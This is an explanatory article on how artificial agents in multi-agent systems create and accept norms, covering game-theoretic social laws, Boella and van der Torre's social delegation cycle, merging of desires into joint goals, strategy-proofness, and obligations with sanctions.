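# How artificial agents create and accept norms: joint goals, sanctions and the stability of social laws

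## What norms are and where artificial agents get them

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act in a shared environment, each making its own decisions. Examples include delivery robots in a warehouse and trading programs in an electronic market. Each member, called an agent, has aims, usually given by its owner, and picks actions to serve them. Agents get in each other's way, but they can also achieve things together that none could alone. Human societies manage much of this conflict and cooperation through norms, such as traffic rules or the duty to pay for what one buys. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have studied whether norms can work the same way among artificial agents.

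A central controller could also prevent collisions by dictating every move, but then the agents would decide nothing. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes the field's problem as making the whole system efficient while respecting each agent's autonomy. Norms are a middle course, because agents know what they ought to do but still decide whether to do it. This leaves open who makes the norms, and whether the agents could make them for themselves.

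### Games, strategies and equilibria

Much of the theory uses the vocabulary of game theory. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, models an encounter between two agents as a game ⟨N, S, T, U₁, U₂⟩. N is the set of agents, {1, 2}, and S and T are the finite sets of strategies available to agent 1 and agent 2. A strategy is a conditional plan that assigns an action to each situation the agent may face. A joint strategy is a pair of strategies, one for each agent, and the functions U₁ and U₂ give each agent's numerical payoff for every joint strategy. Payoffs can measure things other than money. For a robot working under contract, Tennenholtz suggests counting the goals it attains. Both agents know which strategies are available to each of them, but an agent may know only its own payoffs.

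A pure Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy in which no agent can raise its payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. "Pure" means that each agent settles on one strategy instead of choosing at random. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for every agent, because the definition only rules out gains from switching alone.

Two small games show most of what norms can do. In the first, two cars approach each other on an unmarked road, and each can keep to its right or to its left. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they crash and each gets 0. There are two pure Nash equilibria, "both right" and "both left", and they are equally good, so the drivers can't use the payoffs to choose between them.

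The second game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs are as follows, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

An agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only pure Nash equilibrium, and both agents get 2 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

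In the driving game, a norm only has to select one of two equilibria. Once every driver expects the others to keep right, keeping right is in each driver's interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, the norm "cooperate" would move the agents away from the only equilibrium, and an agent that trusts the other to obey gains a point by disobeying. Boella and van der Torre (2006), in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, conclude that the cooperation norm needs a sanction and the driving norm does not.

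### What makes something a norm

There is no agreed definition of a norm. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) thought complete consensus impossible because the word has so many senses across law, sociology, philosophy and computing. For the theory of how agents create norms, a fairly narrow definition works best, in which a norm is an obligation or prohibition addressed to a set of agents who are able to violate it.

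The last clause separates norms from built-in constraints. Andrighetto and colleagues show how a norm can turn into a physical constraint, using the rule that nobody may board a train without a ticket. A railway can post the rule and send inspectors, or it can install a barrier that opens only for a valid ticket. Once the barrier is up, nobody can break the rule, so it no longer matters who would choose to obey it. This is often practical for prohibitions but works much less well for obligations, because a barrier can block an action but cannot make an autonomous agent perform one. A buyer ought to pay for the goods, for example, but the seller can only arrange consequences, such as withholding delivery. The buyer still weighs those consequences against its other aims and may decide not to pay.

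Computer scientists call the two cases hard and soft constraints. A designer who treats every rule as a hard constraint leaves illegal behaviour out of the specification, so the system has no response when an agent breaks a rule anyway. With soft constraints, the designer has to specify what follows a violation, so something must watch the agents and apply the penalties.

Tennenholtz's term "social law" can mislead. A social law restricts each agent's strategies to a permitted subset, which makes it sound impossible to break, like the ticket barrier. The earliest work treated it almost that way, assuming that agents would obey whatever law the designer supplied. Tennenholtz dropped this assumption because, when different people design the different agents, some laws may be irrational for some agents to follow. A law is stable, roughly, if no agent gains by breaking it while the others obey,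 so it makes sense to ask whether a law is stable only if agents can choose strategies outside the permitted subset.

Norms also differ from regularities. Boella and colleagues use "norm" to mean "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group", not an average or a typical pattern. If every car in a town kept right because of a quirk in its steering, a car that kept left would be unexpected and might hit another, but it would break no rule. Boella and colleagues cite the sociologist Jack Gibbs, who in 1965 listed what the various types of norm involve: a shared evaluation of what behaviour ought to be, a shared expectation of what it will be, and particular reactions to it, including attempts to apply sanctions. A regularity by itself provides at most the shared expectation.

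This boundary is less clear than the one around constraints, because some norms rest on mutual belief instead of an authority's decision, and an agent may have little evidence of them except what most others do. The word "convention" also has two meanings. Tennenholtz uses it for a social law that permits each agent exactly one strategy, such as "keep right". In simulation studies it usually means a behaviour on which a population has converged, whether or not any agent regards it as binding. If all the agents in a simulation end up on the right-hand side, they have a convention in the second sense, but showing that they have a norm takes further evidence.

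Not every command is a norm. Suppose a car orders all others to pull over whenever it comes near, because its owner is in a hurry. The order has the form of an obligation addressed to a set of agents, but Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum, who published an account of norm acceptance in 1998, would not count it as a norm. In the passages that Boella and van der Torre quote from them, an agent will not take a prescription as a norm if it believes that the prescription serves only the private interest of whoever issued it. The issuer must also be entitled to issue norms. An ambulance that broadcasts the same order plausibly meets both conditions. The other cars need not know the rule's purpose, as long as they do not believe that it serves only the ambulance's interest.

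A normative system consists of the norms in force and whatever detects and sanctions violations. An earlier definition by Andrew Jones and José Carmo also included the agents themselves. Boella and colleagues object that this definition is too general and leaves out the agents' control over the norms. They define a normative multi-agent system as a multi-agent system together with normative systems, where agents can decide whether to follow the norms. The normative systems also specify how, and how far, agents can change the norms, so agents may help make the norms that bind them.

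### Four origins of norms

Norms are supposed to guide the behaviour that results when many agents act at once, but if no outsider supplies the norms, they have to come from that same behaviour. Boella and van der Torre call this an "apparent recursion" and take it as the problem their model must solve. In the driving game, cars keep right because of a norm that exists because they keep right. This doesn't explain how the first car came to have a reason for choosing the right.

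Boella and van der Torre list four origins that researchers on multi-agent systems have discussed or suggested, and name a weakness in each.

The oldest proposal avoids the circle by having a programmer design the norms before the system runs. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied this "off-line design" for mobile robots. In the driving game, it means writing "keep right" into every car at the factory. Critics have objected that the method suits open systems badly. Open systems let newcomers join, including agents from other makers, and a designer cannot write norms into a car that somebody else builds.

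Alternatively, a single agent can act as legislator while the system is running. It decides which norm to issue, which sanction to attach and how to monitor compliance, and it can respond to events that the designers didn't foresee. Boella and van der Torre worry about security, because an attack or a fraud on that one agent compromises the norms of the whole system.

Norms can also arise without anyone designing them. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, modelled and simulated the spontaneous emergence of conventions in a population whose interactions are partly random. Boella and van der Torre object that conventions develop slowly, if at all, and are hard to change afterwards, so they work poorly where circumstances keep shifting. A population of cars that had come to keep right would have no obvious way of moving to the left together, even if every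 car came to prefer it.

In the fourth arrangement, which Boella and van der Torre call a "democracy", some or all of the agents negotiate their norms. The difficulty is devising negotiation protocols that are both fair and efficient.

Boella and van der Torre find faults in the other three origins but only an open research problem in negotiation, the origin they go on to develop. They give each weakness about a sentence and no experiment of their own, so the list is better read as their reason for choosing the subject than as a finding about which origin works best. Their paper also does not fully solve the problem it assigns to negotiation. It defines which proposals negotiators may make and the order in which they take turns, but by their own account it gives no actual procedure for creating norms, and the model implicitly assumes fairness.

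### The social delegation cycle

Boella and van der Torre call their account of negotiated norms the social delegation cycle, which has three steps. First, the agents or their representatives merge the agents' individual desires into a joint goal that the group adopts. They then turn this goal into a norm, which consists of obligations for individual agents that together achieve the goal, and a control system of monitoring, sanctions and rewards. Finally, each agent decides whether to accept the norm, accepting it if it fulfils a desire that the cycle started with and the agent believes the others will comply. In the driving game, the drivers want to avoid crashes, adopt "no crashes" as their joint goal and settle on the norm "keep right", which each accepts because it expects the others to keep right too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first two steps also succeed: the agents want a payoff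 of more than 2, adopt the joint goal of 3 each and settle on the norm "cooperate". Without a sanction, the last step fails because each agent can work out that the other would do better by defecting.

Boella and van der Torre point out that the first two steps resemble how a single agent makes decisions, since it also chooses a goal and then a plan for reaching it. In a group, however, the members' desires may conflict, and an agent that has agreed to the plan may still leave the work to others.

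The cycle solves part of the puzzle about recursion because it starts with desires, which can exist without norms. For example, an agent can want to avoid a crash before any traffic rule exists. Some circularity remains in the third step, where each agent's acceptance of the norm depends on what it expects of the others, whose compliance depends on what they expect in turn. Boella and van der Torre treat this as a kind of equilibrium, in which agents fulfil the norm given that the others do.

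Boella and van der Torre introduced the cycle in *Delta* (2004), presented at a workshop in Madeira on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Their longer treatment, in terms of negotiation, circulated in 2006 and appeared in a journal the next year (Boella and van der Torre 2007). It joined two lines of research that had developed separately.

One was the game-theoretic study of social laws by Yoav Shoham, Moshe Tennenholtz and others, which has a counterpart for all three steps. The joint goal becomes a payoff level, higher than the agents would expect without a norm, that the law should let every agent guarantee itself. The norm becomes a social law that makes this level attainable, and acceptance becomes a form of stability. Boella and van der Torre found the translation useful but limited. A single payoff level for all agents cannot represent an agent with the power to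 negotiate a better deal for itself than for the rest. The model also does not explain how agents would arrive at the level or the law.

The other line of work was the cognitive theory of Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, which describes what an agent must believe to recognise a new norm and which of its goals could lead it to accept the norm. The theory covers motives at length, but it gives only an informal account of what it means for a norm to be "good for" the group or generally recognised, and it does not analyse how one agent's choice depends on another's.

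Boella and van der Torre wanted to combine the motives in the second theory with the strategic reasoning in the first. Notation was one obstacle, because the game-theoretic version expresses desires as utility functions, the joint goal as a single number and the norm as a set of permitted strategies. They replaced all of these with rules of the form "if this holds, then that", so that an agent's desire, a group's goal and an obligation could be used in the same derivations.

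## Forming a joint goal from individual desires

In the first step of the social delegation cycle, agents whose desires are compatible can adopt all of them as their joint goal. If the desires conflict, the agents have to give some up, and a theory of joint goals needs a standard for acceptable compromises. Boella and van der Torre write each desire as a rule, work out what a set of rules implies, and let agents propose only joint goals that a reasonable method of combining the rules could produce.

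### Desires as rules

A desire consists of a condition and something wanted. "If it rains, I want the window shut" is written rain → shut. The condition may combine several facts. An agent that wants p in all circumstances has the desire ⊤ → p, where ⊤ always holds. The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not".

The arrow differs from the "if … then" of ordinary logic, in which "if it rains, it rains" is always true. Read as a desire, that sentence would mean wanting rain whenever it rains. Boella and van der Torre therefore use a simplified form of input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000. Facts go in, wants come out, and a fact does not become a want just because it went in. The logic has three rules for deriving new desires from old ones:

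- Strengthening the input: from p → r, derive p ∧ q → r. An agent that wants the window shut when it rains also wants it shut when it rains at night.
- Disjunction of the input: from p ∧ q → r and p ∧ ¬q → r, derive p → r. If the agent wants the window shut when it rains at night and when it rains by day, it wants the window shut when it rains.
- Cumulative transitivity: from p → q and p ∧ q → r, derive p → r. If the agent wants the window shut when it rains, and wants the heating on when it rains and the window is shut, it wants the heating on when it rains.

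Four versions of the logic use different combinations of these rules. The weakest, out1, has only strengthening; out2 adds disjunction, out3 adds cumulative transitivity instead, and out4 has all three.

Cumulative transitivity matters most here because it lets the object of one desire satisfy the condition of another. Under out3 and out4, an agent with the desires ⊤ → p and p → r wants r even before anyone has brought about p, whereas under out1 and out2 it wants r only once p is true.

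A set of rules is consistent if, starting from no facts at all, one cannot derive both a want and its opposite.

### What a merging operator has to do

A merging operator ∇ is a function that takes every agent's rules, S, and a set of constraints, E, and returns a single set of rules, ∇E(S). The constraints describe what the agents' desires cannot change, such as the effects of actions. Boella and van der Torre list postulates and accept any function that satisfies them as a merging operator, rather than choosing a particular one.

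| Postulate | In words |
|---|---|
| R0 | If the constraints contradict each other, the result is just the constraints. |
| R1 | If the constraints are consistent, the joint goal is consistent. |
| R2 | The joint goal contains only what follows from all the desires together (R2a). If the desires and constraints are all compatible, the joint goal implies every desire (R2b). |
| R3 | Rewording the desires or constraints without changing their meaning does not change the meaning of the result. |
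| R4 | Suppose two agents merge their desires, and each agent's desires imply the constraints. If the result is compatible with one agent's desires, it is compatible with the other's. |
| R5 | The goal of a combined group follows from the goals that its two subgroups would form separately. |
| R6 | If the two subgroups' goals are compatible, the combined group's goal implies both. |
| R7 | Adding compatible constraints produces no goal that did not follow from the old joint goal. |
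| R8 | If the old joint goal is compatible with the added constraints, all of it survives. |

The list adapts a set of postulates for merging beliefs, which Konieczny and Pino Pérez explain one by one in *Logic Based Merging* (2011). The 2006 version of the adaptation has a small flaw, because R0 and R2a cannot both hold if the constraints are contradictory and do not follow from the desires. R0 therefore has to count as an exception.

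R1 requires the agents to give something up when their desires conflict, and R2b forbids it otherwise.

Some natural methods of merging let an agent gain influence through its choice of words, and R3 prevents this. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2007) describes a method that pools everyone's statements and looks for the largest consistent subsets. Suppose one agent wants both a and b, and another wants at most one of them to hold. If the first agent states its wish as a single sentence, the merged result does not constrain a or b. If it lists a and b as separate wishes, the result includes "a or b".

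R4 is the fairness postulate. If one agent wants p and another wants ¬p, the joint goal cannot contain p, because it would be compatible with the first agent's desire but not the second's. It cannot contain ¬p either, so the group has no outright goal about p. R4 covers only two agents merging their desires, with no others involved.

R5 and R6 resemble the Pareto conditions of social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences. If the day-shift robots in a warehouse would settle on p and the night-shift robots on q, and p and q are compatible, the whole workforce's goal is exactly p and q.

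### Four agents with conflicting rules

Boella and van der Torre illustrate the postulates with four agents that have one desire each: ⊤ → p, ⊤ → q, p → r and q → ¬r. Suppose p means that the loading door of a warehouse is open, q that the cold store is running, and r that the heater is on. The first agent wants the door open and the second wants the cold store running. The third wants the heater on if the door is open, and the fourth wants the heater off if the cold store is running.

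The four rules conflict under out3. Cumulative transitivity derives ⊤ → r from ⊤ → p and p → r, and ⊤ → ¬r from ⊤ → q and q → ¬r. The group would want the heater both on and off, so R1 forbids adopting all four desires.

Under out1, neither step is available. With no facts as input, out1 produces only the wants p and q, because the door isn't open yet and the cold store isn't running. The rules therefore pass the consistency test, and R2b requires the joint goal to include all four. In this example, out2 gives the same answer as out1, and out4 the same as out3.

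Under out3, dropping any one of the four rules restores consistency. Boella and van der Torre name two of the resulting sets as permitted joint goals. One is {⊤ → p, ⊤ → q, p → r}, which drops the fourth agent's desire, and the other is {⊤ → q, p → r, q → ¬r}, which drops the first agent's. The remaining two sets are mirror images of these and are equally eligible. The fairness postulate doesn't protect the agent whose desire is dropped, because no two of the four desires conflict directly. Strictly, an agent may propose only one rule at a time, and the result of some merging operator must contain that rule, so each of the four rules could be proposed by itself.

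Under out1 the agents have only postponed their conflict. Once they open the door and start the cold store, as the joint goal requires, p and q are facts and the rules yield both r and ¬r. *Merging Rules*, by Booth, Kaci and van der Torre, distinguishes weak from strong consistency. A set of rules is weakly consistent if no single rule's condition, taken as input, produces a contradiction. It is strongly consistent if no consistent input produces one. Under out1 the four rules are weakly consistent but not strongly consistent, because the input p ∧ q produces a contradiction.

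The strong test also separates the two joint goals permitted under out3. The set without the fourth agent's desire passes, since its rules can only produce p, q and r. The set without the first agent's desire fails, because it yields both r and ¬r once someone opens the door. That could easily happen, since the first agent still wants the door open.

Booth and colleagues propose an operator that selects some of the largest strongly consistent sets and keeps only the rules that all the selected sets share. There are two such sets here, one without p → r and one without q → ¬r. If the operator selects both, the joint goal is to open the door and run the cold store, with no goal about the heater. This treats the third and fourth agents alike, but neither gets what it wanted.

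### Three groups and five tasks

Boella and van der Torre's larger example has three groups of agents and five tasks. Each agent wants others to do the tasks it cannot do itself.

| Group | Can do tasks | Wants done |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| A2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A3 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Doing tasks 1, 3 and 5 leads to a good result, and doing all five leads to the "best state". The agents adopt the joint goal ⊤ → best state, which commits the group to all five tasks without specifying who does each one.

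The desires in the table don't quite produce this goal. Every agent can do task 3, so nobody has a desire for it, yet the best state requires it. Under R2a, the joint goal can include only what follows from the desires. The example works if the agents also want the best state for its own sake. Boella and van der Torre suggest this when they describe that state as more desirable than what a smaller coalition could achieve.

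Boella, Caire and van der Torre (2008), in *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games*, reuse this pattern of abilities for players planning a joint attack on a monster, but replace merging with a simpler test. A joint goal is a set of goals that the group has the power to achieve. For each agent, the set must include at least one goal that the agent wants and no existing norm covers. In their example, a norm already covers the first goal, so the set must include goal 5 for the second agent and goal 2 for the third. They list two possible joint goals, {2, 5} and {2, 4, 5}.

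Under this test, every agent gets something it wants, whereas merging can drop a member's only desire. However, a joint goal may not exist. If one agent wants only p and another wants only ¬p, no achievable set satisfies both, but a merging operator would still return a result.

### Many permitted goals

The postulates exclude some joint goals but do not determine which of the rest to adopt. Konieczny and Pino Pérez show how much two operators that satisfy the postulates can differ. They work with plain formulas instead of rules, so each agent's wishes amount to a set of outcomes it would accept. In this setting, every such operator ranks possible outcomes by closeness to the agents' wishes and returns the closest ones that the constraints allow. The operators differ in how they measure closeness.

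In the example, four co-owners of a block of flats are considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more of these will raise the rent. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and don't mind the increase. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no increase. Owner 4 wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase, which is impossible because building both raises the rent. The distance between an outcome and an owner is the number of yes-or-no items that would have to change for that owner to accept the outcome.

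| Outcome | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, rent rises | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Tennis court only, no rise | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Car park only, no rise | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

An operator that minimises the sum of the distances selects building everything. An "arbitration" operator, which first minimises the largest distance, selects building either the court or the car park. Both operators satisfy all the postulates.

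In the social delegation cycle, Boella and van der Torre permit a proposal if any merging operator supports it. Agents on opposite sides of a dispute may therefore each have a permitted proposal, and they have to bargain to choose between them. Merging also ignores how much each agent cares about a desire, because the agents rank their desires by priority but the operator receives only the rules, without the ranking.

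### Shared desires, majorities and intentions

A joint goal can be something that no member wanted individually. In the warehouse, the permitted goal {⊤ → p, ⊤ → q, p → r} implies under out3 that the group wants the heater on unconditionally, although no agent had that desire. The first agent cared only about the door, and the third wanted the heater on only if the door was open.

The joint goal can also violate a statement on which all the agents agree. The postulates don't rule this out, although Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that any operator satisfying them keeps an outcome that every agent accepts and the constraints allow. Suppose one person wants to buy a printer and a scanner, and another wants neither. They agree on "both or neither". But buying exactly one device is one change away from each person's wish, while buying both or buying neither is two changes away from one person's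 wish, so the arbitration operator picks exactly one device.

Majority voting would adopt none of the desires in the warehouse, because each has only one supporter out of four, whereas a merging operator can keep three. Voting on each issue separately can also produce contradictions. If one agent wants both the door open and the cold store running, a second wants only the door open and a third wants only the cold store running, then two of the three support each measure, but two also oppose having both.

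This difficulty is general. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that, for all but simple problems, no rule satisfies all of six conditions, which include consistent results, equal treatment of individuals and a separate decision on each issue. The co-owners' operators are distance-based rules, which give consistent results but compare whole outcomes instead of deciding issue by issue.

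Majority voting has a further justification when the question is factual. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that this reasoning makes little sense for goals, because there is no "true goal" for the group to discover.

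A joint intention requires more of the members than a joint goal does. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a framework for modelling strategic scenarios, by default treats a group as committed to p only if every member believes p and intends p. A merging operator, by contrast, computes a joint goal from desires alone. The fourth warehouse agent may not intend to help keep the heater on, so the cycle needs obligations and a separate decision about acceptance.

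### Misreported desires

Merging combines the desires that agents report, so an agent may do better by reporting false ones. Everaere and colleagues give the example of three friends, Marie, Alain and Pierre, planning a holiday. They must decide whether the holiday will be long or short, and whether to go to the seaside, the mountains, both or neither.

Marie would accept a long holiday with both destinations, a short one in the mountains, or a short one at home. Alain would accept a long seaside holiday or a short one in the mountains, and Pierre a long seaside holiday or a short one at home. The long seaside holiday, the short mountain holiday and the short holiday at home tie at a total of 1 under the operator that minimises the sum of distances. The group might therefore choose the seaside, which Marie doesn't want. If she conceals that she would accept the long holiday with both destinations,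 her distance from the seaside holiday rises from 1 to 2. The seaside holiday then drops out of the tie, leaving two outcomes she likes.

An operator is strategy-proof if no agent can ever gain by such a lie. Everaere and colleagues measure an agent's gain in three main ways: whether the result is compatible with its goals, whether the result guarantees them, and what share of the resulting outcomes it accepts. They find that the answer depends heavily on the operator:

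- If the distance records only whether an agent accepts an outcome (0) or not (1), lying never pays on any of the three measures, however the operator combines the distances.
- If the operator counts changes and adds them up, as in Marie's case, it is strategy-proof on all three measures when the would-be liar's true goal is a single outcome. Otherwise it is strategy-proof only on the first two, and only when two agents merge without constraints.
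- The arbitration operator that counts changes is open to lies on the first and third measures even with two agents, no constraints and a single-outcome goal.

Arbitration is more vulnerable to manipulation because it is designed to keep the result close to every agent's desires, so a small change in one agent's report can move it. An operator that protects the worst-off member therefore gives members a stronger reason to exaggerate. The postulates don't rule out manipulation, since only some of the operators that satisfy them are strategy-proof.

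With distance-based operators, an agent never gains on these three measures by claiming to accept more outcomes than it really does, whereas Marie gained by hiding an outcome she accepted. Whether an operator resists manipulation depends on how satisfaction is measured. If agents also value a result that only comes close to their goals, they can manipulate even the operators that use the all-or-nothing distance with sums or arbitration. This can happen with just two agents who each want a single outcome.

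These findings fit the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about voting. If there are at least three alternatives and each can win, every rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings is either open to manipulation or dictatorial. Some merging operators avoid this because agents only sort outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, and the result may contain several outcomes. *Merging Epistemic States and Manipulation* (2021) proves that with richer inputs, under certain rationality conditions, a merging operator is either manipulable or has a dictator in Kenneth Arrow's sense. *Strategy-proof belief merging* describes a framework with graded inputs that avoids such results. Everaere and colleagues attribute such an escape to the assumption that a grade of 3 means the same for every agent, which is hard to defend for preferences.

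All this work concerns formulas, so nobody can say whether the social delegation cycle is strategy-proof until someone chooses an operator for rules. The 2008 protocol may make lying easier. Boella and colleagues add a first step in which agents announce their goals, because agents cannot see each other's private desires. An agent that announces a goal cannot later claim to want the opposite, but the protocol does not check whether the announcement was true. Marie needed to know what her friends wanted before she could lie to her advantage, and public announcements would give the last speaker that information.

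### A minimum payoff instead of a merged goal

In Tennenholtz's game-theoretic model, the joint goal is only a number, the efficiency parameter, which is the guaranteed payoff level. Boella and colleagues compare it to Herbert Simon's "aspiration level", a payoff that an agent with limited reasoning ability treats as good enough. Using a number removes the need to choose between out1 and out3, and it is easy to check whether an outcome reaches it. However, the agents must first express everything they want as payoffs. Boella and colleagues think that players of an online game could not do this, although they could type in their goals in plain language.

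The number also carries less information than a set of rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, "at least 3 each" is enough to single out mutual cooperation. In the warehouse, suppose that an agent gets 0 if its desire goes unfulfilled and 1 otherwise. A minimum of 1 for all four agents is impossible, because the heater cannot be both on and off. A minimum of 0 excludes nothing, because every outcome gives each agent at least 0. No single threshold can therefore express the compromise of fulfilling three desires out of four.

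## Turning a joint goal into obligations and sanctions

A joint goal such as "all five tasks done" does not specify who does the work. The second step of the social delegation cycle turns this goal into a norm, and Boella and van der Torre treat that step as a planning problem. An ordinary planner uses rules about the effects of each action to find actions that lead to a goal. In their version, the rules also cover what follows when an agent fails to act.

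### Obligations defined by their violation

The definition of obligation comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in the 1950s proposed a way to avoid using "ought" as a basic notion. Roughly, an act is obligatory if omitting it leads to a violation. Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, states the same idea in positive form. A is obligatory if e implies A, where e is a constant that stands for "the good thing".

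Boella and van der Torre use a separate variable for each norm and agent. V(n, a) means that the system has recognised a violation of norm n by agent a. No agent can set this variable directly. It changes only through the effect rules, E, which also describe what actions do in the world. Three definitions follow:

- x is obligatory for agent a if, for some norm n, E contains the rule ¬x → V(n, a).
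- s is a sanction for agent a if, for some norm n, E contains V(n, a) → s.
- r is a reward for agent a if, for some norm n, E contains ¬V(n, a) → r.

Suppose a warehouse norm obliges a robot to shut the loading door, and the robot loses its charging slot if it doesn't. One rule leads from "door not shut" to a violation by that robot, written V(n, a), and another leads from the violation to the loss of the slot. If the norm applies only in the rain, the first rule becomes rain ∧ ¬shut → V(n, a). A prohibition on x is an obligation to bring about ¬x, so x triggers the violation. Since x can be a state of affairs as well as an action, a robot can be responsible for the door being shut even if another robot shuts it.

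### Four conditions on a proposed norm

A proposal has two parts, a set of obligations E′ and a set of sanctions and rewards E″. If the joint goal is to achieve g whenever Y holds, agents may propose the pair only if it meets four conditions:

1. The norm is new.
2. If every agent meets all its obligations, old and new, the group achieves g whenever Y holds.
3. It is possible for nobody to violate anything.
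4. Each agent dislikes the sanctions that it could face and wants the rewards that it could get.

Suppose the five-task example has one agent from each group. The first can do tasks 1–3, the second 2–4 and the third 3–5. The proposal gives task 1 to the first agent, tasks 2 and 3 to the second, and tasks 4 and 5 to the third, and fines anyone who leaves an assigned task undone. No such norm exists yet, and if all three comply, they complete the five tasks and reach the best state. Each agent can do its share, no earlier norm forbids it, and none of them wants to be fined, so the proposal passes.

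Small changes make the scheme fail. Without the obligation to do task 4, full compliance no longer produces the best state. If an older norm forbids the first agent to do task 1, that agent will violate a norm whatever it does. Excusing an agent from the remaining tasks is not a sanction for skipping one, because these agents would rather not work.

The formulas in the 2006 paper don't quite capture these conditions. The second condition requires deriving g from the assumption that no violations have occurred, which means getting from "the first agent has not violated the norm" to "the first agent has done task 1". Ordinary logic allows this step by contraposition, which turns ¬x → V into ¬V → x and makes Lokhorst's positive formula equivalent to the definition by violation. The input/output logic that Boella and van der Torre use for their rules has no contraposition, so even their own five-task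 norm fails the formula as printed. Their explanation in words makes the intention clear, and the formula is easily repaired by taking the required actions as input and checking whether g is in the output. The printed formula for the third condition tests only the old rules, so it cannot detect a clash between the new norm and an existing one.

Boella and colleagues avoid both problems in their 2008 version by dropping the rule logic. Instead, a norm assigns each agent a set of goals it can achieve alone. The assigned goals must add up to exactly the joint goal. If the agents could meet all their obligations before the norm was introduced, they must still be able to afterwards.

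### Free riders

None of the four conditions requires a sanction. To show why agents might need one, Boella and van der Torre add two assumptions to the five-task example. The first is that agents would rather not do any tasks, though they care more about getting the others' tasks done. The second is that a task now succeeds if most of the agents assigned to it take part.

Suppose the first group has ten robots, the norm obliges all of them to work on task 1, and the task needs eight. A robot that expects the other nine to work also expects the task to be completed without it, so it can avoid the work and lose nothing. But if three robots reason this way, only seven work and the task fails.

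A sanction changes a robot's incentives because it follows from that robot's own omission, V(n′, a), not from the failure of the task. The absent robot incurs the sanction even if the other nine finish the job. If the sanction is worse for the robot than the work, it does better by working. Whether a particular sanction is large and likely enough is a separate question about the control system.

Free riding can also occur here without spare capacity. The robots in the first group want tasks 4 and 5 done, which other groups do. If that is all they want, each of them gains by skipping task 1, even when no other robot can do it, because tasks 4 and 5 get done regardless. A norm without sanctions can work only if each agent's contribution is needed for something the agent wants more than it wants to avoid the work, such as the best state itself.

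Another solution, then, is to oblige only eight of the ten robots. If they all want the best state enough, each of the eight now has a reason to work even without a sanction. But the other two robots benefit without working, and a single breakdown would make the task fail. Both versions of the norm satisfy the four conditions. Boella and colleagues acknowledge that their account of norm negotiation does not formalise the need for sanctions, which appears only when each agent decides whether to accept the norm.

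### Plans, group obligations and contracts

The obligations in a norm amount to a plan, since they assign the agents actions that lead to a goal. According to Boella and colleagues, a norm differs from a group plan in its control system, because the agents also decide what will happen to any agent that doesn't do its part. If two robots break a norm, it stays in force and they are liable for the sanction, whereas a plan fails once they abandon it.

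A group obligation falls on several agents together and leaves open who does what. Alechina, van der Hoek and Logan, in *Fair decomposition of group obligations*, give the example of a programme committee that has to review the papers submitted to a workshop. Dividing the work is much like creating norms, except that the members start from a duty somebody else has imposed. In Boella and van der Torre's model of this situation, the members negotiate because they fear a group sanction, whereas agents in the social delegation cycle negotiate because they want something. The group sanction falls on the members regardless of who was responsible. They can add their own sanctions for anyone who breaks the agreed division, and there may be a further penalty for leaving the negotiation.

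The parties to a contract, by contrast, have no joint goal. A buyer wants goods and a seller wants money, and they need only agree on an exchange. They also choose their partners, which gives agents with rare abilities a lot of power. Boella and van der Torre, in *Contracts in Multiagent Systems*, model a sale within a larger organisation that recognises and enforces contracts. After both parties sign, the organisation treats the buyer as obliged to pay once the goods have been shipped. The buyer cannot observe the shipment, so under the contract a bill of lading, a document from a third party, counts as proof. If the buyer still doesn't pay, the penalty can be a new obligation to pay double. This second obligation begins only when the organisation recognises the violation and applies the penalty.

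### Choosing among the norms that pass

With one agent per group, there are twelve ways to give each of the five tasks to exactly one agent who can do it. Only the first agent can do task 1 and only the third can do task 5, but two agents can do task 2, three can do task 3 and two can do task 4. Two of the twelve divisions leave the second agent with nothing to do, which the 2008 version explicitly allows. The four conditions do not favor any of these divisions over the others, and they permit any sanction that an agent dislikes, however harsh.

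Alechina and colleagues address how to divide the work. Each agent states which tasks it is prepared to do and how often, and the group looks for individual obligations that stay within these offers and together fulfil the group's duty. They also define a minimal solution, in which no agent has an obligation that the group could drop. Obliging all ten robots when eight are enough would not be minimal.

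In one example, two flatmates need to buy groceries and water the plants on Monday, dust and vacuum on Tuesday, water again on Thursday and dust again on Saturday. Neither can do two chores at once. The first is willing to dust once and vacuum once, and to shop or water as often as necessary. The second offers either to shop once, or to dust once and water twice. If the second only shops, the plan fails because the first would have to dust and vacuum at the same time on Tuesday. If the second instead dusts and waters, there are two solutions, which differ only in who waters the plants on Thursday.

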